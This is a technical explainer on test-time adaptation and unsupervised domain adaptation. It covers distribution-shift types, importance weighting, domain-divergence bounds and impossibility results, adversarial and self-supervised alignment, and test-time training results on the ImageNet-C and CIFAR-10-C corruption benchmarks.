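# Test-time adaptation without labels or rewards

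## Background: what changes at deployment and what a method may use

Test-time adaptation lets a trained machine-learning model keep changing after deployment, using only the inputs it receives, without feedback on whether its answers are right. The practice exists because a model can lose much of its accuracy when the data in use differ from its training data.

Image recognition in fog is a typical case. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a fairly small network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network classified 68.9% of new photographs of the same sort correctly, but only 15.3% of the same photographs under heavy simulated fog. They then trained a second version that also learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no human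 labels. This version's accuracy in fog was 17.0%. When they continued training it on the rotation task as the foggy photographs came in, with one small update per picture, its accuracy averaged 47.6% over all 50,000. The same procedure left its accuracy at 68.8% on clear photographs.

### Source, target and the kinds of shift

The *source* is the distribution a model was trained on, and the *target* is the different distribution it is used on. In the fog experiment, the source is the distribution of clear photographs like those in ImageNet, and the 50,000 foggy pictures are a sample from the target. Any difference between source and target is a *distribution shift*, also called a "domain shift".

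Write x for an input and y for the right answer. A distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each pair, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, Xiao and Snoek (2024) sort shifts by which of these factors changes.

Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The inputs change in frequency or appearance, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clear photographs and 60% of foggy ones. If 90% of the source photographs are clear, its accuracy there is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. On a coast where 90% of the photographs are foggy, its accuracy falls to 63.5%. The classifier is as accurate on each kind of photograph as before, so the drop comes entirely from the larger share of foggy ones.

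Under *label shift*, the class proportions p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Suppose 80% of people with some illness cough and 10% of healthy people do. When 1% of patients are ill, a coughing patient has a 7% chance of being ill, so "healthy" is the better guess. In an epidemic, with 20% of patients ill, the chance is 67% and "ill" becomes the better guess. A model trained before the epidemic now gives the wrong answer for most coughing patients, even though the illness causes the same symptoms as before.

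Xiao and Snoek list two further types. In *conditional shift*, the class proportions stay the same but the appearance of each class changes. Fog added evenly to every photograph also fits this description, so the types overlap. In *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, for instance because annotators adopt a new convention. A pure concept shift doesn't change the unlabelled inputs, so none of the methods here could detect one. Most of the literature addresses covariate shift. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that real shifts are often compound, with covariate and label shift occurring together.

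### Softmax, gradient steps and normalisation layers

A classifier outputs one raw score per class. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. *Entropy*, the sum of −p log p over the classes, measures how spread out these probabilities are. In this example it is 0.83. With three classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

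Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower a *loss*, which measures how bad the output is. For a labelled example the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so 0.665 costs 0.41 and 0.090 costs 2.41. The *gradient* records how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises. A *gradient step* moves every parameter a little the opposite way:

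θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. With a single parameter, a loss of (θ − 3)² and η = 0.1, one step from θ = 1 leads to θ = 1.4 and cuts the loss from 4 to 2.56. Nothing in this procedure requires labels as such. It requires a loss that someone can compute, and the methods in this field differ first of all in what they compute when y is missing.

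Most image networks also contain *normalisation layers*. For each channel (the output of one learned filter), such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. In the common version, batch normalisation, μ and σ come from the current batch of images during training and from stored averages afterwards. The stored averages can be wrong for the images seen after deployment. Suppose a channel has mean 10 and deviation 2 on clear photographs, so a strong response of 14 is normalised to +2. Fog reduces contrast, so the channel's mean falls to 6, its deviation falls to 1, and the same feature now produces 8. Normalising with the stored values gives −1, so the next layer receives a strong response as a weak one. Normalising with the mean and deviation of the foggy images gives +2 again.

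### What each setting may use

Several research areas deal with distribution shift, and they differ mainly in which data a method may use and when. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) compares four settings by their data and losses. The table follows that scheme and adds domain generalisation, source-free adaptation and tailoring. An unsupervised loss needs only inputs, whereas a supervised loss also needs labels.

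| Setting | Source data | Target data | Labels | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None; starts from a trained model | Yes, before deployment | Target | Supervised, on target | None |
| Domain generalisation | Yes, from one or several domains | None | Source | Supervised, on source, often with a term favouring what the domains share | None |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Yes | Unlabelled, from one known target, during training | Source | Supervised on source, plus a loss across source and target | None |
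| Source-free adaptation | In the first stage only | The whole unlabelled set, before predicting | Source, in the first stage only | Supervised on source, then unsupervised on target | None; adaptation is over by then |
| Test-time training | Yes, during training | Unlabelled test inputs as they arrive | Source | Supervised plus self-supervised, both on source | The same self-supervised loss, on test inputs |
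| Fully test-time adaptation | None; starts from a trained model | Unlabelled test inputs as they arrive | None | Unchanged | Unsupervised, on test inputs |
| Tailoring | Yes, during training | One unlabelled query at a time | Source | Supervised; one variant measures it after the tailoring step | Unsupervised, on that query |

Domain generalisation uses no target data, so its designer has to assume that some statistical regularity holds across the training domains and the unseen one, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) explains. Unsupervised domain adaptation is easier because unlabelled target data reveal most of the shift in advance. It is also more restrictive, because the resulting model works only on the target it was prepared for, as *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) objects. Source-free adaptation removes the need to keep the source data. *Do We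 Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) trains a model on source data and transfers only the model to the target, but the method still needs to process a set of target inputs before making predictions.

The last three rows adapt at the moment of prediction. Test-time training requires control over the original training, because the extra task must be included from the start. Fully test-time adaptation removes this requirement. Wang and colleagues wanted to do so because whoever distributes a model may withhold its training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and reprocessing that data at test time may take too much computation. Unlike the other two, tailoring does not depend on a shift between source and target. *Tailoring* (Alet, Bauza and colleagues, 2020) fine-tunes a model on an unsupervised loss for one query and then predicts that query. The aim is to make the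 prediction obey some known regularity, such as a conservation law in physics.

Papers use these names differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) counts source-free adaptation as one form of test-time adaptation, alongside adaptation on a single batch and on a stream. Xiao and Snoek treat it as separate because it adds a stage between training and use. The difference matters when comparing results, because a method that makes several passes over the whole target set has far more to learn from than one that sees each batch once.

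### Not knowing the kind of shift

The methods in the last three rows are designed without knowledge of the target, so they cannot include a remedy specific to one kind of change, such as noise, lighting, texture or class balance.

Preparing a model for a particular change in advance tends to help with that change only. Sun and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues in which training on images with Gaussian noise made networks robust to that noise but no better on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look rather similar to people. Test-time methods instead try to learn about the shift from the test inputs.

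A method that is told nothing about the shift can still make assumptions about it. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) lists some structural assumptions that let unlabelled data help at all. One is smoothness, meaning that inputs close together in a crowded region share a label. Another is low-density separation, meaning that class boundaries run through regions with few inputs. Each kind of loss brings more specific assumptions. Niu and colleagues note that lowering entropy assumes that confident predictions are usually correct, and that a self-supervised task helps only if it is related closely enough to the real one. These assumptions can fail without any visible sign, because two deployments can produce the same unlabelled evidence and call for different updates, as Jhawar and Wang (2026) show in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled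 Evidence?* The account of each method below names the assumption it makes.

### Three design choices

A test-time method has to settle what to minimise, how to minimise it, and what to do with data augmentation.

The *learning objective* is the loss a method uses in place of one computed from labels. It may be based on an artificial task such as predicting an input's rotation, the entropy of the model's predictions, agreement between predictions for several altered copies of an input, or *pseudo-labels*, which are the model's own predictions treated as correct.

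The *optimisation* covers which parameters may change, how many gradient steps they take, and what happens to the changes afterwards. Sun and colleagues updated the lower layers, which the rotation task and the recognition task share. Wang and colleagues updated only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, under 1% of the parameters. Updating fewer parameters limits both the damage an update can do and the correction it can make. An *episodic* method resets the model after each input or episode, while a *continual* method carries its updates forward. In the fog experiment, ten steps on each picture followed by a reset gave 20.0%, against 47.6% for a single step per picture with the changes kept. Keeping the changes relies on the next input resembling the last, and Sun and colleagues state that their online version assumes the shift stays the same or changes smoothly.

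Optimisation also takes more memory than plain prediction, because computing gradients requires storing intermediate results. For ViT-Base, a standard vision model, Niu and colleagues report 5,165 megabytes for Tent and 832 for plain prediction.

*Data augmentation* means altering an input in ways that should not change the correct answer. Sun and colleagues use random crops and horizontal flips to turn one test image into a batch for the rotation task. Other methods compute the objective from the altered copies. In both cases, the designer decides which alterations are harmless for the task. For example, a horizontal flip doesn't change the label of a dog photo, but it turns a "b" into a "d".

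### The corruption benchmarks

Much of the evidence in vision comes from three test collections, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, designed. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 types of corruption by algorithm:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
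- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes at five severities, which makes 75 test sets. The fog is a randomly generated cloud-like texture that differs for every image. The CIFAR versions apply the same corruptions to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 10,000 very small images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

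The rules reflect the assumption that the shift is unknown in advance. Researchers train on clean images and may use cropping, mirroring and other distortions, but should not train on the 15 test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruption types for tuning, so researchers don't need to tune on those 15.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. At the highest severity, the unadapted ImageNet network of Sun and colleagues correctly classified 43.9% of images with altered brightness but only 1.3% of those with Gaussian noise. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities of each corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruption types is the *mean corruption error*. ResNet-50, a larger relative of the network in the fog experiment, made 55% as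 many errors as AlexNet on clean images and had a mean corruption error of 77%. Papers on adaptation mostly report plain error or accuracy instead. Some report it at severity 5 only and others average it over all five severities, so figures from the two groups are not comparable.

These benchmarks test little besides covariate shift. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of every class, and corrupting them doesn't change that balance. Sun and colleagues also shuffled the images before streaming them, so their model received a steady mixture of classes under one corruption at a time. Images from a camera on a road have neither a steady mixture of classes nor only one corruption at a time.

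The corruptions in ImageNet-C have also become familiar to many newer vision models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found similar pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images on which many of these models train. Across the 58 models they tested, average accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C was close to or above 60%, and the scores had levelled off. Fog is still unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet alone, as in most of the early adaptation experiments, but not to a web-trained model. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics built from other pictures and a checkerboard of bright and dark squares. Models differed far more on these, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers.

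## Before 2019: domain adaptation with unlabelled target data at training time

The idea of learning from test inputs is older than deep networks. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, contrasted the usual *inductive* problem of finding a rule for every possible input with a *transductive* problem. In the transductive problem, the learner also receives the specific inputs that need labels and has to label only those. He argued that someone with little information should solve the problem at hand directly, without first solving a harder, more general one.

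Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with one labelled example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 11. From these two examples alone, the natural boundary is 5.5. Now suppose the unlabelled inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. They fall into two groups with a gap between 6 and 9, so a boundary at 7.5 looks better, and it moves the input 6 from B to A. The unlabelled inputs changed the answer only because the learner assumed that a boundary should run through a gap between groups of inputs.

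In domain adaptation, the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate this with heart disease. The labelled patients come from a hospital in Budapest and the unlabelled ones from a hospital in Long Beach, California, where the age distribution is different. A linear classifier trained on the Budapest patients to predict disease from age and cholesterol fits the Long Beach patients badly.

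### Importance weighting

The oldest remedy is to keep the source examples but count some of them more than others. A model's expected loss on the target equals its expected loss on the source once each source example carries the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

This holds under covariate shift, because p(y | x) is then the same for source and target and cancels out of the ratio. The weight depends only on inputs, so estimating it requires no target labels.

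The classifier from the previous section is wrong on 5% of clear photographs and 40% of foggy ones. The source is 90% clear and the target is 90% foggy, so each foggy source photograph gets the weight 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and each clear one gets 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. The weighted source error is 0.1 × 9 × 40% + 0.9 × 1/9 × 5% = 36.5%, which equals the error on the coast. Training on the weighted loss shifts more of the model's limited capacity to foggy photographs.

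The method needs source and target to overlap. If only one source photograph in 10,000 is foggy, its weight is 9,000, and a handful of pictures determine the result. If none is foggy, the weight is infinite and there is no example to apply it to. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) measures the overlap by C, the smallest ratio of source to target probability at any input. Under covariate shift, the target error is at most the source error divided by C. If C is 1/9, a source error of 8.5% guarantees only that the target error is at most 76.5%. Estimating the ratio may also require unrealistically large samples from the target.

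Overlap is also a matter of degree. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) measures it by how quickly the ratio of source to target probability in a small ball around a typical target input falls as the ball shrinks. If the source fills a square and the target lies on a line through it, importance weights do not exist, but source labels still help because there are source examples close to every target input. If the source lies on the line and the target fills the square, source labels are of little use. These limits hold even with unlimited unlabelled data.

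### What the target error depends on

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for two-class problems on which many later methods rest. For any classifier h from a family H, such as all linear classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

plus a correction for finite samples that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.

The *source error* ε_S(h) is how often h is wrong on the source. Labelled source data give a direct estimate of it.

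Two classifiers from H may disagree with each other more often on one domain than on the other. The *divergence* d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs in H. If some pair disagrees on 5% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs, and no pair has a larger difference, half the divergence is 0.20. The definition uses no labels. In practice, researchers approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

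The *joint error* λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H can achieve. If no classifier in H does well on both domains, learning from the source can't be expected to help.

If the source error is 3%, half the divergence is 0.20 and the joint error is 4%, the target error is at most 27%. The proof compares h with the best joint classifier h\*, whose source and target errors add up to the joint error. On the source, the rate at which h and h\* disagree is at most the sum of their errors. On the target, that rate is higher by at most half the divergence. Adding the target error of h\* gives the bound.

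Computing λ requires target labels. Most of the bounds tabulated in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) likewise contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can do without either a small divergence or a small joint error if covariate shift is the only other assumption. Their proofs construct pairs of problems that give the learner identical data but require opposite answers.

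Suppose the labelled source has a cluster of cats on the left and a cluster of dogs on the right. The unlabelled target has one cluster at the top and one at the bottom, as if the source had been rotated by 90 degrees. If the rotation was clockwise, the cats are now at the top. If it was anticlockwise, they are at the bottom. The source labels and target points are the same in both cases. Covariate shift holds in both because the source and target points do not overlap, and λ is zero in both because one diagonal line classifies all four clusters correctly. But the correct target labels in one case are the opposite of those in the other, so any classifier's target error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. More unlabelled target data would show the shapes of the clusters more precisely, but not which cluster contains the cats.

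A small divergence is also insufficient without a small λ. In one of their examples, source and target points alternate closely along a line, so any interval contains nearly equal shares of both. Every source point has the label 0. The target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the available data would be the same in either case.

Importance weighting can also increase the error on the target. Suppose the source is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. Each available classifier predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, with an error of 10%. If the target lies entirely between 0.9 and 1, weighting moves the threshold to 1, so the model predicts 1 for every target point, whereas the unweighted model predicts 0. Weighting then cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels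 are 1, as in the source, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0.

These are worst cases, and real problems usually have more structure. Ben-David's 2012 talk shows that learning can become possible under low-density separation, the assumption that class boundaries lie mostly in sparse regions. With covariate shift and enough overlap, copying the label of the nearest source example then works, even without unlabelled target data. Such data become necessary when the classifier must come from a restricted family, such as straight lines, and several lines are equally good on the source. The target inputs then show where mistakes would be most frequent. However, Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total sample required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of it may be unlabelled.

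### Matching feature statistics

Deep networks offered another way to use the bound. A network computes intermediate *features* from an input and classifies those. If training makes the features of source and target inputs similar, the divergence between the domains falls, at least as the final classifier receives them. The usual loss is therefore

classification loss on source + α · distance between source and target features

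where α sets the balance. Each training step takes a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images, and changes the whole network to lower the sum.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the distance between the average source and target features after both sets of features are transformed. Without the transformation, different distributions can have the same average. Suppose one feature takes the values −1 and 1 on the source and −3 and 3 on the target. Both averages are 0, but if each value z becomes the pair (z, z²), the averages are (0, 1) and (0, 9). A *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, makes it possible to compare averages under a very large set of transformations without computing each one. Some methods based on MMD choose the kernel that makes the distance largest, then train the network to shrink that distance.

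CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko's 2016 deep version defines the distance as the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, divided by 4d² for d features. In the example the variances are 1 and 9, so CORAL detects the mismatch, but it would miss a difference in the averages alone.

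### Adversarial alignment

The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, replaces a fixed statistic with a trained one. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, took the bound almost literally. If a classifier that separates source from target can measure the divergence, then features on which that classifier fails should have a low divergence. Their network has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier, and each training step runs as follows:

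1. The feature extractor processes some labelled source inputs and some unlabelled target inputs.
2. The label predictor computes the classification loss on the source inputs.
3. The domain classifier guesses for every input whether it came from source or target, and computes its own loss.
4. The label predictor and the domain classifier each take a gradient step to lower their own loss. The feature extractor takes a step that lowers the classification loss and *raises* the domain loss.

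A *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier makes this possible with ordinary training software. Ganin and Lempitsky had introduced it a year earlier in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. Suppose that, for one parameter of the feature extractor, the gradient of the classification loss is 0.2 and the gradient of the domain loss is −0.5. Ordinary training would add them to get −0.3 and raise the parameter, which makes the domains easier to tell apart. If the layer multiplies the domain gradient by −1, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the parameter falls.

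In a small test, Ganin and colleagues drew two interlocking crescents of 150 labelled points each, and rotated a second, unlabelled copy by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the original points correctly but not all the rotated ones. With the adversarial term, the same network classified every point in both sets correctly. The bound also requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label predictor, because a less flexible one could miss differences that affect the labels.

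Opposing objectives make training unstable. If either side gets too far ahead, the domain loss can swing wildly or training can diverge. It is also hard to know when to stop, since there are no target labels to check progress against.

### Self-training with pseudo-labels

Self-training, which does not aim at alignment, starts with a model trained on the source, uses it to predict labels for the target inputs, and trains it on the most confident predictions as though they were correct. It then repeats the cycle with the improved model. If 900 of the first 1,000 confident predictions are right, the hope is that those 900 help the model on the target more than the other 100 hurt it. But training on the wrong labels also makes the model more confident in them.

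Asymmetric tri-training (2017) guards against wrong labels by having two classifiers propose them and training a third on the target inputs where the two agree. DIRT-T (2018) starts with adversarial alignment, then refines the model on target inputs alone. It lowers the entropy of predictions to push class boundaries away from regions dense with data, and limits how far each update can move from the previous model. Two years later, entropy became the objective for adapting without source data.

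### A self-supervised task on both domains

Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, sought alignment without opposing objectives. If labels existed for both domains, training a single classifier on both would suffice. In their absence, a task whose labels come from the image itself can take its place. The method, often called UDA-SS, minimises

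L_main(source) + Σ_k [ L_k(source) + L_k(target) ]

where each L_k is the loss on one such task. The tasks are predicting whether an image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, whether it was flipped vertically, and which part of the image a crop came from. All tasks share one feature extractor, and each has only a single linear layer of its own, so that most of the work happens in the shared features. After training, the extra layers are no longer needed.

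The method depends on choosing a self-supervised task that ignores the differences between the domains. If the target images are a darker version of the source images, a network can predict rotation without knowing the brightness, so the features for that task can be the same in both domains. Reconstructing pixels, however, requires knowing the brightness. Earlier work had used reconstruction as the extra task, as *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) recounts, but Sun, Tzeng and colleagues found that in their method it barely beat training on the source alone and was sometimes worse. Running the self-supervised tasks only on the target also helped very little.

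The table gives some of the accuracies they collected. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M has the same digits over coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are both sets of small photographs of objects.

| Method | MNIST → MNIST-M | MNIST → SVHN | SVHN → MNIST | STL-10 → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 81.5% | 35.7% | 73.6% | not reported |
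| Asymmetric tri-training | 94.2% | 52.8% | 86.2% | not reported |
| DIRT-T, source only | 58.5% | 27.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| DIRT-T, adapted | 98.9% | 54.5% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| UDA-SS, source only | 44.9% | 30.5% | 92.2% | 56.1% |
| UDA-SS, adapted | 98.9% | 61.3% | 85.8% | 74.0% |

The methods use different networks, so each method's gain over its own source-only result is more informative than the ranking. For UDA-SS, results range from a gain of 54 points to a drop of 6. The drop occurs on SVHN, whose images often include parts of neighbouring digits. A network can detect the rotation from these parts without looking at the central digit, so the features it learns do not help it recognise that digit. This problem would not have shown up in the rotation loss.

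The gains were modest on a harder problem, labelling every pixel of a street scene. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues trained a network on scenes from a computer game and tested it on real dashcam images. Their adaptation method raised the score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 25.3 to 28.9. CyCADA, which redraws source images in the style of the target, scored 39.5, and the two methods combined scored 41.2. A network trained with labels for the real images scored 67.4.

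To decide when to stop training, they tracked the distance between average source and target features and the error on held-out source data. They divided each by its lowest value during training and chose the point where the sum was smallest. The distance could serve as a check because their method never minimises it directly. With MMD, it would be part of the loss, so a low value would be weak evidence that adaptation had worked.

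### Aligned features and unequal classes

Even perfect alignment can cause errors when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. Suppose half of the source photographs show cats and half show dogs, while 90% of the target photographs show cats and 10% show dogs. If training has made the distribution of features identical in both domains, the classifier must answer "dog" equally often in both, because it sees only the features. A classifier that is right about every source photograph therefore answers "dog" for half of the target photographs, so at least 40% of its target answers are wrong. A network trained without alignment might have recognised cats and dogs in both domains, but alignment had to give many target cats the same features as source dogs.

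Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version for two classes:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The inequality applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features. In the example, D_labels is 0.38 and D_features is 0, so the two errors must add up to at least 7%. The direct count gives 40%, so the bound is loose. But it applies to every method that aligns features, including those that process source and target with different networks.

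Matching the two domains can fail even when their class proportions are equal. In another of their examples, the source is spread evenly from −1 to 0 and the target from 1 to 2. The correct label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so a simple rule is right on both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains cover the range from 0 to 1 and match perfectly, but the label 1 is then on the right half in the source and on the left half in the target. Every classifier's error rates on the two domains now sum to 100%. In terms of the earlier bound, the shift cut the divergence to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1, and the rise in λ cannot be detected from unlabelled data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion, with an example in which the usual objective is at its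 minimum and the target error is arbitrarily bad.

Zhao and colleagues then trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with unequal class proportions. Target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theorem, though the datasets differ in more than class balance. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in data they had deliberately unbalanced. They suggest aligning the class proportions as well, which first requires estimating those of the target.

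### Starting from large pretrained models

By 2025 and 2026, most research on unsupervised domain adaptation no longer started from networks trained only on source data. A common starting point is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images. CLIP can match an image to a class name without any labelled source data, so adaptation becomes a fairly small correction. A typical recipe freezes most of the model and trains a linear classifier on the labelled source data and on target images with confident pseudo-labels, lowering the confidence threshold as training goes on. Self-training has thus stayed in use longer than many of the techniques once combined with it. Some newer work aims for robustness to deliberately manipulated images as well as accuracy on ordinary ones.

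Pretraining helps because it supplies information that the impossibility theorems assume is unavailable. In the two-cluster example, a model pretrained on many captioned images of cats may recognise which target cluster contains cats, and so choose between the two labellings. Where the captions give no clue, as with an unfamiliar medical scanner, the theorems still apply. Pretraining also makes benchmark results harder to interpret, for the same reason as on ImageNet-C. From 2021 onwards, tests on natural shifts suggested more modest gains than the digit collections had.

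### One target, collected in advance

Each of these methods adapts a model to only one target domain. If the weather changes from fog to snow, someone must notice the change, collect unlabelled snowy photographs, retrieve the source data and train again. This may be acceptable for a fixed target, such as one hospital's scanner, but not for a camera on a car, where conditions keep changing.

Sun, Tzeng and colleagues suggested that self-supervision might allow adaptation with very little target data, but left this for later work. Adversarial methods need enough target data to estimate a distribution, whereas a self-supervised task has a loss even for a very small sample. Test-time training needs only a single test image, and in one experiment it even beat UDA-SS.

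## From 2019: training on a self-supervised task at test time

Sun and colleagues removed the need to collect target data in advance by treating each test input as a hint about the distribution it came from. For example, an unlabeled photograph taken in fog still shows the fog and how much contrast is left. Their method therefore doesn't anticipate any particular shift. It computes parameters θ(x) from each image x, without its label, instead of using the same θ for every image.

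A fixed model prepared for many conditions often gains accuracy in some and loses it in others, whereas a model that changes with each input needs to suit only that input. For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained a network on deliberately manipulated images, using a method called adversarial logit pairing. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with heavy Gaussian noise was 77.3%, against 49.5% for an ordinary network. But it was less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images (83.5% against 91.1%) and on images with altered contrast (26.4% against 75.0%).

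In 2018, Assaf Shocher and colleagues trained a network to enlarge a single photograph by having it reconstruct that photograph from a smaller copy. Sun and colleagues name this work as a key inspiration.

### The algorithm

The network is Y-shaped. Its lower layers, with parameters θ_e, turn an image into features. The network then splits into a main branch θ_m, which recognises the object, and a self-supervised branch θ_s, which predicts the image's rotation, as in UDA-SS. The 18-layer ImageNet network splits after the third of its four groups of layers.

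1. During training, the network lowers the sum of both losses on the labelled source images: l_m(x, y; θ_m, θ_e) + l_s(x; θ_s, θ_e).
2. When a test image x arrives, random crops and horizontal flips turn it into a batch of slightly different copies. The network rotates these and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss alone, θ_e ← θ_e − 0.001 ∇l_s(x; θ_s, θ_e), with a fresh batch for each step.
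3. The main branch, which has not changed, classifies x from the updated features.
4. The network discards the update and restores the original θ_e for the next image.

The learning rate of 0.001 is the same as in the last stage of ordinary training, so it needed no tuning on shifted images. The online version takes one step per image and does not reset the parameters, so updates carry over from each image to the next.

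Batch normalisation works badly with this procedure because copies of one image give poor estimates of the mean and standard deviation the layer needs. Sun and colleagues used group normalisation instead, which computes these values within each image. With batch normalisation, the version with resets still helped, but the online version did not work.

The method slows prediction by a factor of twice the batch size times the number of steps, so 32 copies and ten steps would make it 640 times slower. Sun and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this time, which they tested only lightly. The first is to adapt only when the rotation loss is high. About 80% of test images fell below their threshold, and the other 20% contained most of the errors. The second is to take a single step at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of ten steps, which worked almost as well.

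### Results on corrupted images

Learning rotation prediction during training may by itself make a network more robust. Sun and colleagues therefore included a joint-training baseline, which learns both tasks but does not change at test time. The table gives accuracy at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C |
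|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | 91.1% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| Joint training, no adaptation | 91.9% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 14.4% |
| Test-time training with resets | 92.1% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 16.4% |
| Online test-time training | 91.8% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 33.7% |

Adapting the model to each image separately, then resetting it, gave higher accuracy than joint training on all 15 corruptions in both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The average gain was only about two percentage points. Keeping the updates from one image to the next added another 11 points on CIFAR-10-C and 17 on ImageNet-C, so most of the benefit came from a long run of images that shared one corruption. On ImageNet-C, accuracy had risen substantially after 10,000 images and was still rising at 50,000, so a shorter stream would give lower averages.

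The gains varied by type of image corruption. Under Gaussian noise, ImageNet accuracy rose from 2.1% with joint training alone to 26.3% with online training. Under frosted-glass blur, accuracy was 6.7% without any updates and 6.6% after 50,000.

To test whether the corruption has to stay constant, Sun and colleagues also gradually increased the noise on CIFAR-10 images over the stream, from the lowest severity to the highest. All the models got worse as the noise grew, but the online version declined more slowly than joint training.

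### Comparison with a method that saw the whole test set

UDA-SS, the earlier method that trains on rotation in both domains, is the method most similar to test-time training. In this comparison, UDA-SS received all 10,000 corrupted test images, without labels, during training, while online test-time training could learn only from images it had already reached. Online test-time training was still more accurate on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and averaged 79.6% against 77.4%. Its largest lead was on frosted-glass blur (65.6% against 56.3%). UDA-SS was more accurate on impulse noise (79.2% against 69.4%) and contrast (88.4% against 84.4%).

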